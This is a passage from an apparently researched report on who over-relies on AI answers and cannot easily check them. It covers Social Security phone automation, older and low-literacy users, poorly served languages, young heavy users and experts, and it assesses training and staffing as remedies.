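| Said "I don't know", money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Correct, no money at stake | 28% | 11% |
| Correct, money at stake | 27% | 16% |

Offering people money made them ask the AI less often and answer more accurately, but they still did worse than people who had no AI. In another experiment, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically, as summaries now do in search engines, and the share of people saying "I don't know" fell from 35 to 1 percent.

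The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so their results show how people treat bad advice, not how often they receive it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes similar research at the Wharton business school, in which people accepted wrong AI answers 80 percent of the time. The Wharton researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

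*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students' conversations with ChatGPT while they worked on quiz problems, appears to contradict these results. In 46 cases, students ignored a correct suggestion and then got the answer wrong, while in only 13 did they follow an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer. But the second kind of mistake is possible only when ChatGPT is wrong. The study lists only nine cases in which students rejected an incorrect suggestion and got the answer right, so they followed bad advice more often than they corrected it, although the numbers are very small.

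### Does knowing less about AI make people keener to use it?

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who know less about AI are generally more willing to use it. This suggests that the people least able to check an AI's answer may be the most inclined to ask for one. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurer which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

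In one of the paper's seven studies, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its work unchanged). Each additional correct answer went with a rating 0.05 points lower, so a student with 20 correct answers would rate their use about half a point lower than one with 10. The difference is modest, and 42 percent of the students failed an attention check. Larger online samples showed the same pattern.

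Tully and colleagues found that people who knew little about AI were keener on it, even though they thought it less capable and feared it more. They attribute this to awe, because these people were more likely to see AI as magical when it did something that seems to need human qualities, such as judging a joke. In the last study, with 1,006 people, the pattern reversed for tasks that do not seem distinctively human, with people who knew more about AI more willing to use it.

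A reanalysis weakens the result for chatbots. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) used public data from the one study that asked people, 401 in all, which AI tools they had used. The overall pattern held, but the original analysis had averaged five kinds of tool, and most people had never used four of them (image generators, scheduling tools, website builders and health apps). For those four, people whose AI knowledge was one standard deviation higher had about a third lower odds of having tried the tool. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, there was no clear relationship after adjusting for age, income and other traits, though a weaker version of the relationship reappeared with the original paper's adjustments.

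Inouzhe Valdes reproduced the original result before splitting it up, so this is not a failed replication. But the evidence that people who know little about AI use chatbots more is weak. Surveys in several countries also find that people with more schooling use AI more. Both findings can be true if schooling and work bring people into contact with AI, and those who don't understand how it works are less wary of it once they encounter it.

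### When AI answers the phone

The strongest case of dependence is the one McGing ran into with Social Security, which pays American pensions and disability benefits. Callers to its national number can choose an automated service or ask for an employee. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) found that automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in the 2024 financial year and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025. Part of the increase came from a chatbot that can answer 74 common questions.

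These callers depend on a much simpler system than ChatGPT, but they did not choose it, so a survey of chatbot use would miss them. The agency served 68 million callers in 2025, 65 percent more than the year before. Automation handled about half of them, or 2.9 million calls a month, up from roughly a tenth. The number who reached an employee fell about 12 percent, from some 37.6 million to 33.1 million, so automation accounted for all of the growth in callers served.

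Callers can try to reach an employee instead, but it takes time. The agency's main measure, the average speed of answer, had fallen to 7 minutes by September 2025. That average counts anyone who accepts a callback as having waited zero minutes, and about seven in ten of those who reached an employee had accepted one. The average wait for a callback that month was 62 minutes, and people who stayed on the line waited 19. The agency cancels any callback it has not made by the end of the day. About 25 million calls ended that year without service.

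Service has improved since then, according to the agency. *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes and says that call routing and automated voice systems handled 40 percent of calls. A caller with a simple question is probably better off than in 2023, when the average wait peaked at 42 minutes. But AARP, the American association for older people, reports that the agency no longer publishes all of its waiting times. The agency has also lost many of the people who could take over from a machine. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* reports that about 7,500 employees, or 13 percent, left in the year to January 2026, including more than 3,000 who had served visitors or callers. The centre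 is a think tank that opposes the cuts, but its figures come from the government's personnel office.

Least is known about whether callers can check the answers. The agency offers a satisfaction survey only to callers who speak to an employee, and 87 percent of those who responded in 2025 said the agency had resolved their problem on first contact. Callers who deal only with the automated system can leave comments on the agency's website, which suits people who are already online. A caller who hung up believing a wrong answer would therefore be hard to find in the agency's records.

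Older people generally know that AI makes mistakes, but not much about why. EY's *Understanding older generations' adoption of AI* (2026), a survey of 2,515 people aged 60 to 85 in 16 countries, found that 24 percent were quite or very familiar with AI. Eight in ten knew that its output is not always accurate, but fewer than half knew that it can reflect biases in its training data. Inexperience does not seem to make older people more suspicious of AI. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) compared 56 younger adults, 84 percent of whom had used large language models, with 74 older adults, 12 percent of whom had. The two groups' trust in AI did not differ significantly, though a sample this small could miss a moderate difference.

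Many bank customers in Britain have lost their branch, and some now bank through a relative. The remaining offline options are also becoming harder to find. Age UK reports that organisations often publicise them badly and sometimes advertise them only online. Karen, 67, who has never been able to use a computer, told the charity, "I feel I've had choice taken away."

### Languages that models handle badly

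People who speak a language with little text online get worse answers from AI, and many have fewer ways to check them. The test scores that Daepp and Slaughter used imply that the models were wrong about 59 percent of the time in the five African languages tested and 35 percent in the European and American ones. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but if two people check equally carefully, the one who gets more wrong answers will still believe more of them.

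Many speakers get round this by writing in English, which probably gets them better answers, but they then have to judge those answers in a second language. People who know only the local language cannot do this, and some could not check a written source in any language. HelpAge India's *Climate Resilient Ageing* (2026) surveyed 2,224 older people in rural India. Of the 59 percent who had no formal education, 97 percent could not read or write. A voice assistant might be the first information service that some of them could use alone, but they would have to ask another person whether its answers were right.

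Low use protects this group for now. Daepp and Slaughter cite research showing that countries whose languages are common in AI training data have adopted AI at about twice the rate of other countries. But adoption could rise faster than accuracy, particularly if governments move services onto AI phone lines in languages the models handle badly.

### Poor and phone-only users

People who go online only by phone have good reason to check AI answers less, because checking usually means opening another page and comparing it with the answer, which is slow on a small screen and uses up data. Nobody seems to have measured whether they do check less. People who cannot pay may also get weaker models, and the gap in quality can be large. On the film questions, stronger models were often right where the researchers' cheaper model almost always failed, though all of them missed the hardest questions.

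It is also unclear who relies on AI systems most. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, the Italian survey, found that people with training in AI were more likely to use chatbots for learning and creating things, while use for companionship and looking up information did not depend on competence. It also cites a study in which people of lower social status used chatbots more for entertainment, where mistakes would do them less harm. But the 1,906 respondents to the Italian survey volunteered for an online questionnaire, and 69 percent were graduates, so it provides little evidence about people with a prepaid phone and no degree.

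### In place of a doctor, lawyer or teacher

A person who has a doctor can ask that doctor about a chatbot's answers. Someone who uses a chatbot because they cannot see a doctor has no doctor to check its answers with, so the same use of AI can be harmless for the first person and risky for the second.

About a quarter of Americans under 50 use chatbots for medical advice, as do smaller shares of older people, according to Pew Research Center. The survey did not cover legal advice or whether these people also saw a doctor, so it does not show how often chatbots replace professionals. Some users are surely preparing for an appointment, which helps them question their doctor rather than making them dependent on a chatbot.

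Schoolwork is the main use of AI in many poorer countries, where teachers are often scarce. An assistant there may take the place of a tutor the family could not afford. But access alone does not guarantee learning. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by the same researchers in which pupils with access to ChatGPT gave deep and accurate explanations in only about half of their science tasks.

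A teacher's involvement helps only if the teacher can predict what pupils will do. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 87 university educators, who then built 214 chatbots. The researchers compared how the educators tested the chatbots with how people later used them, in more than 17,000 messages over a year and a half, and found that the two did not match.

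### Heavy young users

Young people rely heavily on AI, but most of them could do without it. In Pew Research Center's survey, 21 percent of adults under 30 used chatbots several times a day, about the same as the 23 percent of people aged 30 to 49. Emotional use is more common among the young. Among adults under 30, 20 percent turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 13 percent of those aged 30 to 49, and 7 percent use them for companionship.

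Experiments show that students check AI answers poorly. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. The pupils adopted 52 percent of the wrong answers. The puzzles came from a competition for children four or five years younger, so most of the pupils probably knew enough maths to check the answers.

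People who use AI heavily are not necessarily careless with it. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months worked back and forth with it more than newer users did and were much less likely to hand over a whole task, though the people who kept using it may have been careful from the start.

For young people, dependence would mostly mean losing a skill or the habit of asking other people, and that loss takes years to show. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) reports what dependence on a chatbot means to 290 Americans aged 18 to 25. The researchers recruited them through an internship newsletter and a paid survey site, and all used chatbots at least weekly. Their accounts can help researchers write better survey questions, but cannot show how many young people are dependent.

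### Countries that rely on foreign models

The best-known AI assistants, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, all come from American companies, so most countries rely on models that foreign companies built and can withdraw. When the Italian authorities banned ChatGPT for a time in 2023, programmers' output fell significantly and recovered only after they found ways round the ban, according to research that the Italian survey cites. The ban shows that a government can refuse a foreign system, and the fall in output shows that programmers had come to need one within months of its release. However, a few weeks' disruption in one occupation is much less than national dependence.

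Tully and colleagues compared 27 countries and found that public attitudes to AI products were more favourable in those with fewer AI specialists. A country with twice as much AI talent as another scored about six points lower on a 100-point index of attitudes, or a little under four after allowing for income, schooling and life expectancy. With only 27 countries, many other differences between them could explain this. Whatever the cause, countries with fewer specialists would have fewer people able to test a foreign model in their own language or against their own laws.

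A government, unlike an individual, can run, test and adapt a model that its maker has published for anyone to use. This removes the risk of a company switching it off, but it takes money and skilled staff, which are scarcest in poorer countries.

### Experts over-rely too

Even well-educated people may be unable to check AI systems properly, because very few people outside the companies can examine how the leading models work inside. Experts also accept wrong answers from AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with ordinary paid participants on judgements about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the others 75.5 percent. Knowledge of AI may also add false confidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated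 their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

The objection refutes the simple view that informed people check and uninformed people are fooled. The tutors' advantage of nine or ten percentage points is real but small. People can still be unequally exposed, because checking an answer usually requires a second source, such as a colleague, a textbook or a doctor, rather than a look inside the model. Some people have much less access to such sources than others. If expertise protects people so little, differences between groups will depend more on who has another source to consult than on who understands AI. That makes a staffed phone line more valuable and general lessons about how AI works less so.

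### A second opinion on banks and landlords

AI assistants may also help people with little education question what others tell them. A tenant who receives a threatening letter has usually had to find an adviser or take the landlord's word for the law. A chatbot can explain the letter in plain language for free and draft a reply. The tenant then depends less on the landlord, even without being able to check the chatbot's answer. A tenant who refuses this help because the chatbot might be wrong leaves the landlord's account unchallenged, and the landlord has more reason to mislead.

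Some indirect evidence supports this. Inouzhe Valdes cites research in which the least skilled workers gained most from AI assistance. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) cites work showing that chatbot conversations can weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Neither result involves a dispute with a bank or an official. A good test would follow people with similar disputes, some with an assistant and some without, and record who got the money or kept the home.

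How much the objection matters depends on what help people had before. An assistant that is right four times in five leaves someone who had no adviser better off, but someone whose adviser it replaced worse off. A public office can produce both results if it adds a chatbot at night, when nobody answered before, and removes the staff who answered during the day.

### Can training or human help protect people?

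Brief training changes behaviour in some trials and backfires in others. The most encouraging result comes from Orchinik and Rand, who had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with an AI that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that chatbots can have motives beyond accuracy and may present one side. Without the warning, participants' views shifted by an average of about eight points on a 100-point scale. The warning cut that shift by 48 percent and did not significantly reduce general trust in AI. Participants read it just before a conversation they knew was coming, so the effect may be weaker for someone who saw a leaflet months earlier.

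Puppart and Aru had less success. Half of their pupils spent about four minutes reading a longer text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. These pupils adopted 49 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 56 percent among the other pupils, a difference that could easily be chance in a group of 36. But they also rejected 37 percent of the correct answers, compared with 19 percent among the others. The text seems to have made them more suspicious in general but no better at telling good answers from bad.

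Experiments in Paderborn had a similar result. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and let its quality decline. Urging participants to be distrustful did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to the researchers' centre, TRR 318.

Practice may work better than warnings. Clerc and colleagues ran a two-hour workshop in a French school, where pupils practiced judging and improving a chatbot's answers. Two days later, pupils did science tasks with a chatbot, using suggested questions that were sometimes too vague. After accepting a vague question, pupils who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for those who had not. They also judged the answers more accurately and scored modestly higher. But the school assigned whole classes to the workshop, not individual pupils, and the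 researchers excluded 27 pupils who attended it but missed the test. Two days is also too short to show whether the habit lasts.

Many other programmes measure only what people say about themselves. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people acted as a language model in training and afterwards rated their own AI literacy higher than a comparison group of 133 did. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* (2025) describes a small pilot that used a chatbot to teach older adults about AI. Their AI literacy scores rose, but the pilot had no control group and many participants were highly educated.

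The largest effort to reach people at real risk is in India. HelpAge International's *An inclusive digital future for older people* (2026) describes a pilot in 110 villages that aimed to give older people the confidence to use AI and the judgement to decide when to use it. The charity ran it with the consultancy EY and two Indian partners, and 4,137 people completed it. Eight "digital champions" and 40 village volunteers supported them, about one volunteer for every hundred learners. Completing the course does not show that people can spot a scam or a bad answer, which would require testing them some months later alongside people in similar villages without the course.

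Keeping staff on the phones is a more direct remedy than offering courses. In July 2025 the Social Security Administration began moving about 1,000 field office employees a day onto its national number, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5. Other changes that summer may have contributed, and those employees could not serve visitors while they answered calls. But waits fell at once for every caller who wanted a person, including people no course would have reached.

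### How strong is the evidence for each group?

This table ranks the groups by how well researchers have documented the three tests, with the strongest evidence at the top.

| Group | Reliance | Checking | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older and disabled callers to Social Security | Automation served about half of callers | Almost no data | An employee, after about an hour's wait for a callback |
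| Heavy young users | A fifth use chatbots several times a day | Poor in experiments with students | Most have one |
| Speakers of poorly served languages | Low so far | More errors to catch, less to check against | English, for those who know it |
| People using AI in place of a professional | Common for medical advice | Not measured | Not measured |
| Countries relying on foreign models | High in most countries | Fewer experts in some | Published models, for those able to run them |
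| Poor and phone-only users | Not measured separately | Probably harder on a phone | Not measured |

The order would be different if the groups were ranked by danger. Young people come second because researchers often study students, who are easy to recruit, though most young people have somewhere else to turn. Phone-only users come last because hardly anyone has surveyed them, though they are likely to have less money for a doctor or lawyer and fewer ways to check an answer. Researchers already survey people about whether they use a chatbot for medical advice. Also asking where else they could have gone would fill several of the gaps in the table.
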